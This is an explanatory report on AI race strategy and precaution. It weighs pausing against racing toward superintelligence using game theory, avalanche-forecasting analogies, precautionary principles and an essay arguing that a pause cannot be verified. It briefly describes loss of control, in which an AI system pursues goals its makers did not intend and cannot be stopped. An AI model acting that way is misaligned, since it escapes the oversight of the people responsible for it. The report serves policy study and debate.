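# Whether uncertainty that cannot be reduced argues for caution or against it in high-stakes technology races

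## The question and the ideas it rests on

A technology race is a contest between states or companies to be first with something that each expects to shift the balance between them. When nobody can tell how dangerous a course of action is, it usually makes sense to hold back, but in a race this is also dangerous because a rival may press ahead. The leading case is artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who agree on how little is known about it have drawn opposite conclusions about whether to stop building it.

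A hiker who cannot tell whether a snow slope will avalanche illustrates the case for caution. Going around would take her a few hours and crossing could kill her, so she goes around. She doesn't need a probability to decide this, and learning that nobody could give her one would hardly encourage her to cross. Precautionary principles apply the same reasoning to public policy, where it seems to support pausing a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

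*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a February 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts this for mountain slopes but denies that it applies to superintelligence. A state that pauses is safe from its rival only if the rival stops too. The rival might continue in secret, and nobody can defensibly estimate how likely that is. If the rival succeeds, the state that paused may end up permanently subordinate. On this view, a state that pauses is gambling with its sovereignty, and the gamble looks worse the less the state can find out about its rival.

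Pausing here means stopping development of the contested technology for a time, either alone or by agreement. Racing means continuing to develop it at least as fast as the rival, openly or in secret, so a state that signs an agreed pause and quietly keeps working is racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) define the terms a little differently in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic preprint. In their model, a racing state continues with standard safety precautions and accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a pausing state halts temporarily to maximise safety. They defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide, but it leaves out states that only slow down or that continue while spending more on safety.

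### What is at stake

A technology race is high-stakes, in the sense that matters for the argument, when it combines a large prize for the winner, lasting subordination for the loser, and some chance of a catastrophe that would harm both. Most technology races lack this combination. A firm that comes second with a new display screen loses money, but its customers are probably better off.

The prize and the subordination usually rest on the assumption that the technology has a decisive threshold, a level of capability beyond which nobody can overturn the leader's advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give such an advantage only if it brought a very sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and defeated existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. Many people in Washington talk as though something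 like this is true. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, and Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erode any lead.

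This race differs from older arms races because the catastrophe would be shared. The usual form of that catastrophe is loss of control, in which the system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and they can't stop it. That would hurt the state that built the system as much as its rival. How bad it would be relative to losing the race (call the harm from ruin D) depends on values as well as facts. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance that the first atomic test would burn off the atmosphere. A state that cares only about its own survival might consider ruin and losing the race equally bad.

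### Risk, uncertainty and waiting

The standard distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances, from calculation or from past statistics. An insurer, for example, can estimate roughly how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is close to unique. The conduct of a great power during a pause on superintelligence is plainly uncertain in this sense.

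Knight was reserved about whether uncertainty of this sort needs its own rules of choice. He wrote that when only a single instance is at issue, the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct, because a person turns her opinion into something like odds and feels about it as she would about any other odds. He added that an intelligent person rarely treats a single case as wholly isolated, except when a decision stakes her entire fortune or her life. The size of the stakes and how often she is likely to face anything similar should then count alongside the probability. Knight's account therefore supports treating a superintelligence race as special because it is enormous and happens once, but gives much less support to the idea that a state without statistics must do without estimates.

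In the rest of this report, uncertainty is irreducible if no evidence obtainable before the decision would remove it. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty does not settle whether waiting for evidence would help. Roulette on a fair wheel is pure risk, yet watching it all night teaches a player nothing about the next spin. The side effects of a new drug are at first uncertain in Knight's sense, but a clinical trial can resolve much of that uncertainty. Irreducibility also depends on the deadline, since a question that cannot be answered by next spring may be easy to answer in ten years.

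### Three things a state does not know

"We cannot know" covers at least three different gaps in knowledge, and the debate often runs them together.

One uncertainty is whether the technology is dangerous. Let r, the ruin probability, be the probability that the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone once anyone builds it. Experts' estimates of r vary widely. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are around 5 per cent, and that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. Their own figure of 15 per cent is a judgement based on such surveys, which they acknowledge carry a lot of model uncertainty.

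Another question is whether the rival will hold back. The rival's breach probability, q, is the probability that it races even though the other side has paused. Evidence about what a rival is doing now bears on q only indirectly. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They may well be right, but that describes China's conduct while America is developing AI at full speed. An American pause might make racing less attractive to China, by removing the fear of losing, or more attractive, by making the race winnable.

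The gap between rivals also matters. A state with a long lead can pause for a while and still be ahead when it resumes, which a state level with its rival can't count on. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the pull towards racing is strongest when rivals are nearly level. But leads in AI are hard to measure. Satellites can photograph planes and missiles, while Rendall and colleagues describe AI as hard to count and existing assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.

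An example from Katzke and Futerman combines r and q. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as loss of control. Not building is then twice as likely to lead to the worst outcome, so the United States builds.

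This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two outcomes are equally bad. Suppose instead that subordination is a loss of 1 and ruin a loss of D, and that China's project runs the same one-in-ten risk of ruin. America's expected loss is 0.1D if it builds and 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1D) if it abstains, since a Chinese project would end in subordination nine times out of ten and in ruin the tenth. The two are equal when D is 2.25. If ruin is worse than that, America should abstain, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

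### Rocks and pursuers

The gaps also differ in whether the unknown thing responds to the person facing it. Snow doesn't respond to what the hiker does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One bridge is safe, rocks sometimes fall on another, and cobras live on the third. Watching the rocks doesn't change how often they fall, so after a while she might work out that they would kill her 10 per cent of the time, and the cobras 20 per cent. She can then weigh those odds against, say, a day's walk to the safe bridge.

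Now suppose she is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will expect her to take it. That gives her a reason to risk the rocks, but the pursuer can work that out too. She can't settle the matter by watching the rocks, because each one's best choice depends on what the other expects them to do. Game theory is the study of choices with this structure.

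In the AI case, r is roughly like the rocks and q like the pursuer, but r is not purely a fact of nature, because people in a hurry skip precautions. Rendall and colleagues warn of this race to the bottom on safety. How dangerous the technology is therefore depends partly on whether anyone is racing to build it.

### Two games

Much of the disagreement about pausing is over which of two simple games the race resembles. In each table below, a state picks a row and its rival picks a column. Each cell gives the state's payoff first and the rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

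In the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the other side does:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival pauses, the state gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. Critics who say that a moratorium on superintelligence is unworkable because each side would cheat have this game in mind.

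The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. With the encyclopedia's numbers, and pausing in the place of hunting stag:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| State races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here a state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but doubt about the other side stands in the way, which is why some writers call this a trust dilemma.

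Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because even the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy. In their illustrative payoff table, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it pauses alone. These values assume that the table lists the second player's payoff first, as their argument requires.

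Suppose the rival will race with probability q whatever the state does. In the hare-and-stag table, pausing has an expected payoff of 4(1 − q) and racing always yields 3, so pausing is better only if q is below 25 per cent. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, pausing yields 10(1 − q) and racing yields 2(1 − q) + q, so pausing is better if q is below 8/9, about 89 per cent. Neither set of payoffs is based on measurement, but both games are stag hunts, so knowing that a race is a stag hunt is not enough to determine how likely the rival must be to race before racing becomes the better choice.

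The two games differ in whether a state would rather win alone or have both sides hold back. A lone racer that is certain to finish first gains V if the technology works and loses D if it brings ruin. If r is the risk of ruin and mutual restraint counts as zero, the racer's expected payoff is (1 − r)V − rD. At the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues use, the racer prefers mutual restraint only if D is more than about 5.7 times V. At 5 per cent, D has to be more than 19 times V. Two governments with the same information about the rival could therefore be in different games because one of them considers ruin worse.

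Other payoffs are also possible. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both develop safely earn 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering "deadlock". It presents no dilemma within a round, because both players earn more by racing than by both developing safely. The whole game becomes a dilemma only when the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent. At the other extreme, Roussel and colleagues describe a "Safe Harmony", in which catastrophe looks so bad that both states pause. They also describe "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to get ahead.

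### Dominance

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Racing dominates pausing in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt, where pausing is better if the rival also pauses.

Dominance doesn't use probabilities, so it appeals to people who distrust them. A country that knew racing was the better choice in every column could ignore q. But dominance is a strong claim, because it fails if pausing is better in even one state of the world, however unlikely. The choice would then have to rest on something else, such as an estimate of q or a rule for deciding without one, and pausing might still be wrong.

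The tables also assume that each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. If one side instead moves first, in full view, the problem largely disappears in the stag hunt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the second hunter sees the first go after the stag and joins in. Moving first doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the second player still does better by defecting. A state can pause publicly, but it can't make its rival's move visible, and a rival that says it has paused may have moved the work somewhere else.

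## Why uncertainty favours caution on an avalanche slope

The hiker at the snow slope has an easier problem than a state in either of these games. Suppose going around adds three hours to her trip and she can expect to live another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. On a crude count of hours, the shortcut is worth taking only if its chance of killing her is below about 1 in 117,000. She doesn't know the chance. It could be 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000, but every figure that seems plausible to her is far above 1 in 117,000, so she goes around.

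She doesn't need a probability because every value the evidence allows lies on the same side of the threshold. Her ignorance would matter if the detour were dangerous too. Suppose a storm is coming and the longer route carries a 1 in 500 chance of dying of exposure. That figure falls inside her range for the slope, so she would want to know whether the slope's risk is nearer 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. A race can easily be like this second case. In the hare-and-stag table, pausing stops being the better choice once q passes 25 per cent, so a government that doesn't know whether q is 10 or 40 per cent can't tell whether pausing is better.

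### How forecasters handle a suspected weak layer

Avalanche forecasters deal with this kind of uncertainty every winter. Persistent slabs are among the hardest cases. In these, a cohesive layer of snow rests on a buried weak layer that bonds to it only slowly. The Colorado Avalanche Information Center's *Persistent Slab* warns that such a layer can keep producing avalanches for months, that people often trigger them from flat ground some distance away, and that a lack of recent avalanches doesn't always mean the problem has gone. It advises choosing conservative terrain and keeping "a wide safety buffer to handle the uncertainty".

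For most people, the buffer is a limit on slope angle. Avalanche Canada, in *Persistent Slabs Persist into March*, describes how professional operations dig snowpits, throw explosives and track each slope's history through the winter before they let anyone ski it. A weekend skier can't do that, so where forecasters rate the danger Considerable, she should keep to slopes of less than 30 degrees and also check the angle of the slopes above her. Where they rate it High, the next step up, she should stay out of avalanche terrain altogether. She gives up a lot of good skiing on slopes that would have held, because she can't tell which ones they are.

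Uncertainty can also raise the danger rating itself. The radio station CJWE reported a Considerable rating for the mountains west of Calgary and attributed it to uncertainty about a layer of weak crystals 40 to 60 centimetres deep, on which several avalanches had run that week. Good signs don't remove the uncertainty quickly. Eric Trenbeath, a Utah forecaster, described a snowpack that had gone more than three weeks without a deep avalanche and on which most stability tests produced no reaction. He still called it a "low probability, high consequence scenario", and wanted to see two feet or more of new snow land on it before he could feel good about it.

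According to Avalanche Canada, a buried layer may slowly gain strength, making avalanches less likely. But those that do happen tend to be larger, and the cracking and collapsing that would have warned a skier become rare. SnowBrains' *Utah Avalanche Center Describes How Best to Approach a Moderate Avalanche Danger* includes the account of a skier who felt good about the conditions and had made about five turns when the slope broke two to three feet deep, well above the skier.

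Forecasters are quite open about how little they know. In a forecast that Drew Hardesty reproduced on the Utah Avalanche Center's website, one forecaster admitted to "a lot of unknowns and a lot of unknowables" and planned to add some extra safety margin that day.

### The chance that the reassurance is wrong

Suppose the hiker digs a pit anyway, likes what she finds, and concludes that the chance of dying is only one in a million. That would make the shortcut worth taking, but the figure is only as good as her reading of the snow. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows from this. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe X, the result is the probability of X on the assumption that the expert's argument, A, is sound. The probability that matters is

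P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the hiker has misread the snow, and a misread slope would kill her 1 time in 100, her risk of dying from a misreading is 1 in 10,000. That is more than ten times her threshold, and the one in a million adds very little to her total risk.

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it does, the true figure is just over one in a million. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is a reasonable assumption. They cite a statistical model on which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious errors also occur when the stakes are high.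 The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model.

The main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, yet the Moon and stars are still there. A collider at Brookhaven had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, even if its survival was unlikely. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, but the original safety case had been flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities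 below 10⁻⁴⁰. Human reasoning is not reliable enough to support such a small number as an estimate of the actual risk.

Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty could, in general, lower a probability estimate as well as raise it. It raises the estimate in their cases only because the estimate starts so close to zero, and extremely high estimates should come down for the same reason. An estimate of 10 per cent might move only to 10.001 per cent.

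In the debate about AI, the correction would therefore barely change estimates of r such as 5 or 15 per cent. It matters for people who claim to be nearly certain. An AI company might put the chance of its system escaping control at one in a million, and an inspector might give the same figure for a breach of an agreed pause going unnoticed. Both figures are probably far too low. A strategist who is 99.99 per cent sure that the rival will cheat should also be less sure.

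*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related argument that the worse a possible disaster is, the less it should take for people to heed a warning about it. Its example is the *Challenger* space shuttle, where the engineers who warned against the launch had no large trials to draw on. The paper points out that risk managers routinely have to rely on rough and contested probabilities from experts' judgement. They can't avoid this by doing nothing, since that is also a choice.

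A low bar need not mean that anyone can stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. For AI, the paper argues that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues argue that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two fears cancel. In a technology race, pausing and racing could each plausibly end badly, and nobody can assume that those risks cancel.

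### Where the race differs

Caution is right on the slope mostly because of the circumstances around the uncertainty. A hiker who turns back loses an afternoon but stays safe. If she waits, the snow may settle, and she will learn more from tomorrow's forecast. No opponent takes advantage of her delay, and nobody gains much by crossing first. Skiers compete for untracked snow, but those who arrive later only have to ski through someone else's tracks.

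A state that is thinking of pausing alone may have none of these advantages. It loses little by pausing only if it has a long lead. Its researchers could use the time to make the technology safer, which would lower r itself, much as the healing of a weak snow layer reduces both the danger and the uncertainty. But the rival can use the same time to catch up, which matters most if the technology has a decisive threshold, because the aim is then to cross it first.

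If both sides agree to pause and keep to it, they regain most of the advantages a hiker has in turning back. Neither side falls behind or takes the risk first, and both benefit from the extra time. Each side still has to worry that the other hasn't really stopped.

### The precautionary principle

*Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the precautionary principle partly to frustration with cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm and got it too late. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). If there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone "cost-effective measures". States are to apply the principle according to their capabilities.

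The Rio version rules out one excuse for inaction but does not specify what to do. A government would be using that excuse if it refused to restrain AI because nobody had proved it dangerous, or if it ignored a possible secret rival programme because nobody had proved that one existed. Whether a unilateral pause is a cost-effective measure depends on whether the rival stops too, and people disagree about that.

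About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wrote that precautionary measures should be taken even when cause and effect are not fully established, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. This works if someone has the authority to forbid the activity until the proponent provides that proof. A regulator has that authority over a chemicals company, but the United States and China don't have it over each other.

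The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact "core" principle in 2006, building on the work of John Rawls. It uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too timid to be a general rule. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields either 7 or 6 and the other either 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore allows it only under these conditions:

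- The probabilities are unknowable or very insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The avalanche slope meets all of these conditions. The hiker has no reliable estimate of the probability of an avalanche, she cares little about saving three hours once she is sure of getting home, and being killed is an unacceptable outcome and a realistic possibility.

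The race meets some of these conditions. Reliable probabilities are scarce. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster says the realism condition guards against acting on every catastrophe someone can imagine, and notes that Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". Ruin seems to meet this condition, because many AI researchers put its chance at 10 per cent or more. So does a secret breach, because states have often hidden weapons programmes. Whether a state cares about gains above the minimum depends on its aims. A government that wants to dominate the world cares a great deal, while one that only wants to be left alone may not.

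Maximin makes sense only if the worst outcome of the chosen option is acceptable, and pausing alone fails that condition. If the rival races, the state that pauses may lose its sovereignty, and it may also be ruined, because the rival's system could escape control just as its own could. Racing doesn't guarantee an acceptable worst outcome either, so Gardiner's principle doesn't settle the choice between racing and pausing alone. It does support an agreed pause that both sides can rely on, because the worst outcome is then something like the world as it is now.

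*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule could capture what people mean by precaution, and offers a handful of practices from navigation instead. Avalanche advice fits this view fairly well. When the snowpack is doubtful, forecasters tell people to ski gentler slopes rather than telling everyone to stay at home. In a technology race, the equivalent would be slower development or more spending on safety.

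### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made perhaps the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in 2005. On his reading, a strong version of the principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates possible risks too, so the strong version forbids both regulating and not regulating.

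Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds this principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall says that Sunstein's argument works only if any risk at all triggers the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are typically about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to serious threats, and in the historical cases that defenders cite, the harms on the two sides were usually far from equal. Avoiding asbestos, for example, would have raised building costs but prevented cases of lung disease.

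This reply to Sunstein is good for asbestos but weak for a race to superintelligence, where neither risk is obviously smaller. Loss of control and subordination to a hostile power are both serious threats, and people who disagree about pausing often disagree about which is worse or more likely.

Daniel Steel's 2014 version of the precautionary principle is meant to avoid paralysis through proportionality. It begins with a rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Whoever applies it must then specify a harm, how much must be known about it, and a precaution. The precaution has to be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle doesn't also count against it. It also has to be efficient, meaning that it is the least burdensome of the consistent precautions.

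If a government adopts the rule "avoid any course of action that could plausibly end in catastrophe", and counts both ruin and subordination as catastrophes, it must reject racing because of ruin and pausing alone because of subordination. The rule therefore fails the consistency test. It still fails if only ruin counts and a reckless rival might build the technology, because pausing alone then leaves ruin plausible. The government could act only on dangers above a certain probability, but it would then need the estimates of r and q that it hoped to avoid. A reliable agreed pause passes the test more easily. Safety work that gives up little of a state's lead might too, and if it reduced the danger enough, efficiency would favour it as the less burdensome option.

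Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes an alternative that keeps probabilities but gives bad outcomes more weight. Ordinary expected utility weights the value of each outcome by its probability. In Buchak's theory, a cautious person may weight the better outcomes by less than their probability, for instance by its square, and give the remaining weight to the worse ones. Unlike maximin, this still counts what precautions cost. Buchak concludes that governments should accept large costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster.

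The same attitude can favour racing. In the hare-and-stag table, a state that squares the probability of the better outcome values pausing at 4(1 − q)², which is more than the certain 3 from racing only if q is below about 13 per cent. For a state that averages the outcomes, the threshold is 25 per cent. Weighting bad outcomes more heavily makes pausing less attractive here because the worst outcome in the table belongs to the state that pauses alone.

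However, racing does not guarantee a payoff of 3. Suppose the 3 is an average that includes a 15 per cent chance of ruin, and that ruin is worth 0, the same as being left behind. The cautious state then values racing at 2.55 and should pause if q is below about 20 per cent. More caution lowers the value the state places on both options, and the payoffs determine which falls more.

### Precaution as a reason to attack

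Governments have also used precautionary reasoning to justify war. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, argue that the United States in effect adopted the precautionary principle in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which called for action against emerging threats "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The Bush administration also shifted the burden of proof to Iraq, which had to show that it had no weapons of mass destruction, much as the Wingspread rule shifts the burden to a chemicals company. Yet the American government had often criticised the principle when others applied it to beef hormones, genetically modified food and climate change. Stern and Wiener observe that the political right tends to favour precaution in national security and oppose it in environmental policy, while the left tends to do the reverse.

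Runciman (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle*, found the same reasoning in Tony Blair's defence of the Iraq war. A year after the invasion, when nobody had found the weapons, Blair accepted that his critics might have been right about the threat, but argued that the consequences would have been much worse if they were wrong than if he was. Runciman asks how a policy can be precautionary if it means being ready to throw away lives on a supposition. He doesn't think limiting the principle to environmental policy would help, because restrictions on carbon emissions can also lead to deaths by slowing growth in poor countries.

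The most extreme form of this reasoning is known as the "one percent doctrine", after a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind about the Bush administration. It holds that a government should treat a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. In a race for superintelligence, the doctrine can't help a state choose between racing and pausing alone. Most people would put both r and q above 1 per cent, so the state would have to act as though the technology were certain to bring ruin and the rival were certain to build it. Neither choice could then save the state.

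So both pausing, which guards against ruin, and racing, which guards against subordination, can be called precautionary. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Taking Environmentalists Seriously* saw the same pattern in the debate over Iraq and called the precautionary principle useless because it "could cut either way".

Stern and Wiener are less dismissive. They point out that policies that make a government less likely to miss a real threat generally make it more likely to act against one that isn't there, for example by starting a needless war. They recommend considering all the risks a measure would reduce or increase, including how adversaries would respond. A state that pauses alone would therefore have to weigh the reduced danger from its own project against the greater chance that its rival wins, perhaps with a less careful project. A state that races would have to consider the chance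 that it frightens a hesitant rival into racing too.

Runciman adds that people can often compare options even when they can't estimate how likely a threat is. Nobody could say how likely al-Qaida was to get a nuclear weapon from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan, but it was fairly clear that a war with Iraq would be less risky than a war with either of the others. Similarly, a government may have no idea what q is and still be able to tell that a given safety measure would reduce its lead much less than a complete halt would.

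### A crowd on thin ice

The hiker risks only her own life. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers about AI's risks, used an analogy in which the danger is shared. A crowd is standing on thin ice, with great riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might sprint.

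People make this argument when they say that a responsible company or country should build superintelligence before a reckless one does. Being slightly more careful than Bob is not enough to make the argument work. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Bob will sprint, and a 10 per cent chance that the ice breaks if he does. If the other man walks, the crowd faces a 2 per cent risk. If he sprints and this makes Bob give up, the crowd is safer only if his own sprint has less than a 2 per cent chance of breaking the ice, so he has to be more than five times as careful as Bob. If his sprint makes Bob run too, it can only add to the danger. Two sprints that each carry an independent 10 per cent risk will break the ice 19 per cent of the time.

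The analogy leaves out the possibility that whoever reaches the shore first could rule everyone who comes after. The man would then have a reason to sprint even if he were no more careful than Bob. Grace acknowledges that the game depends on whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster. It also depends on how much safety people gain by going slower, and on how others respond.

She thinks people can often coordinate their way out of such traps, because they can talk to each other, make commitments and observe whether others keep them. This is easy on open ice, where everyone can see who is running. A rival with a secret AI project would be harder to observe, like Bob in thick fog.

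## The argument that a rival's intentions cannot be known

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a state that has paused work on superintelligence can't count on waiting to resolve its uncertainty, because nothing it could observe in time would show whether its rival had really stopped. The essay, presented as a test of a popular idea, says that the risk of terrible outcomes is real. It still concludes that no rational state that wants to survive can choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks the technology is.

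The essay argues that a pause would work only if four things were true: the contest went on indefinitely, states could verify compliance, pausing was the rational choice for a state that can't estimate the odds, and uncertainty favoured caution. It argues that all four are false. The formulas here are reconstructed from the essay's wording, with invented numbers to show how they work.

### A game that someone can win

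In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. Repetition can change this, because two states that face the same choice every year can each pause for as long as the other does and threaten to race permanently after a breach. A family of results in game theory, known as the folk theorem, shows that such threats can sustain cooperation if the players care enough about the future. The author thinks that nuclear deterrence works this way, and that every proposal for a coordinated pause, whether a voluntary moratorium or a binding treaty, relies on the same logic.

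The race to superintelligence is different, on this view, because someone can end it. In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. The race has such a state if there is a decisive threshold after which the leader's rivals stop competing and give in, even if the leader isn't all-powerful. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction can still believe in such a threshold. The blogger thezvi writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that, even if readers dismiss the danger to humanity, imminent superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't developing it.

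The author then makes a mathematical argument. Let p₁ be the chance that someone crosses the threshold in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second year if nobody has crossed it by then, and so on. The chance that nobody ever crosses it is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

The chance of the game continuing forever is above zero only if the yearly chances of it ending shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The author expects those yearly chances to hold steady or rise as computing power grows and more competitors join, which would make the chance of playing forever zero. The author treats a positive chance of playing forever as a condition of the folk theorem, and so concludes that cooperation can't last.

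The arithmetic is right, but cooperation doesn't need any chance of playing forever. If each year has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the chance of reaching 100 more years is about 1 in 38,000, and the chance of playing forever is zero. Yet the game lasts ten years on average, so with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier, mutual pausing is worth 3 × 10 = 30 to each state. A state that breaches gets 4 in the first year and then 2 a year for an average of nine more, which comes to 22, so it does better by keeping to the pause. With these payoffs, the threat works whenever the chance of another year is at least 50 per cent.

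A remark in one of the essay's footnotes is much stronger. The folk theorem can still hold when a game ends at random, but here the game ends because one player chose to win it. A state that crosses the threshold in secret wins the prize, and nobody can then punish it. Suppose a breach has a chance s of ending in a decisive win worth 100, and otherwise the rival finds out and the breach yields 22 as before. Breaching then yields more on average than the 30 from pausing if s is above about 10 per cent. If the win is worth 1,000, a chance of less than 1 per cent is enough.

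The problem therefore depends on the size of the prize and the chance of getting away with a breach, and both are debatable. If a breach takes four years of work, the rival has four years to notice and respond. A lead that rivals could erode by spying or catching up would be worth much less than 1,000. The essay's premise holds only if the threshold exists, a secret project can reach it, and the other side learns of it too late to respond.

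### Research that looks like compliance

The argument that the other side would learn too late rests on a contrast with nuclear weapons. A state has to use a nuclear weapon to win a war with it, and everyone knows within minutes when it does. Reaching superintelligence is itself the decisive act, and it could happen inside a building that looks no different from outside. If the state that gets there first can secure its advantage before anyone detects it, the threat of retaliation won't deter that state.

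Secret nuclear programmes also leak. The essay calls the rate at which a covert programme gives off observable evidence the "dormancy defect", and puts it well above zero for nuclear work and near zero for AI. The lower the rate, the less a state can infer from seeing no evidence. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that a secret programme would have a 5 per cent chance each month of producing visible evidence. A cheating rival would get through three years without producing any only about 16 per cent of the time, so three years without evidence should lower the state's suspicion from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the monthly chance is only 0.1 per cent, the same three years should lower it only to about 29 per cent.

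Whether covert AI projects really leak so little is an empirical question, but the essay approaches it theoretically, through the idea of a "splice program", a line of research that looks exactly like safety work or the development of specialised AI until it crosses the threshold. The author argues that because general-purpose software can do either job, a complying rival and a cheating one would produce almost the same record of computing use and published research, and no monitoring scheme, however detailed, could distinguish them with the required confidence in time.

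### Canonical and non-canonical probabilities

The theory comes from a longer companion essay by the same author, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, which is mostly about the chance that AI will kill everyone. The essay calls a probability canonical if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. Its main example is the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth. Astronomers can estimate this without anyone having seen such an impact, because they agree on how orbits work and every new observation bears directly on the answer. As they gather data, they converge on the same narrow estimate, whatever they believed at the start.

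The author thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is different, since people disagree about the mechanism itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, answered with a parable about a cult that welcomes an incoming asteroid in the hope of immortality. Another year without a disaster fits both pictures equally well. The author calls this "evidential screening", meaning that the evidence so far can't be used to estimate the quantity in dispute.

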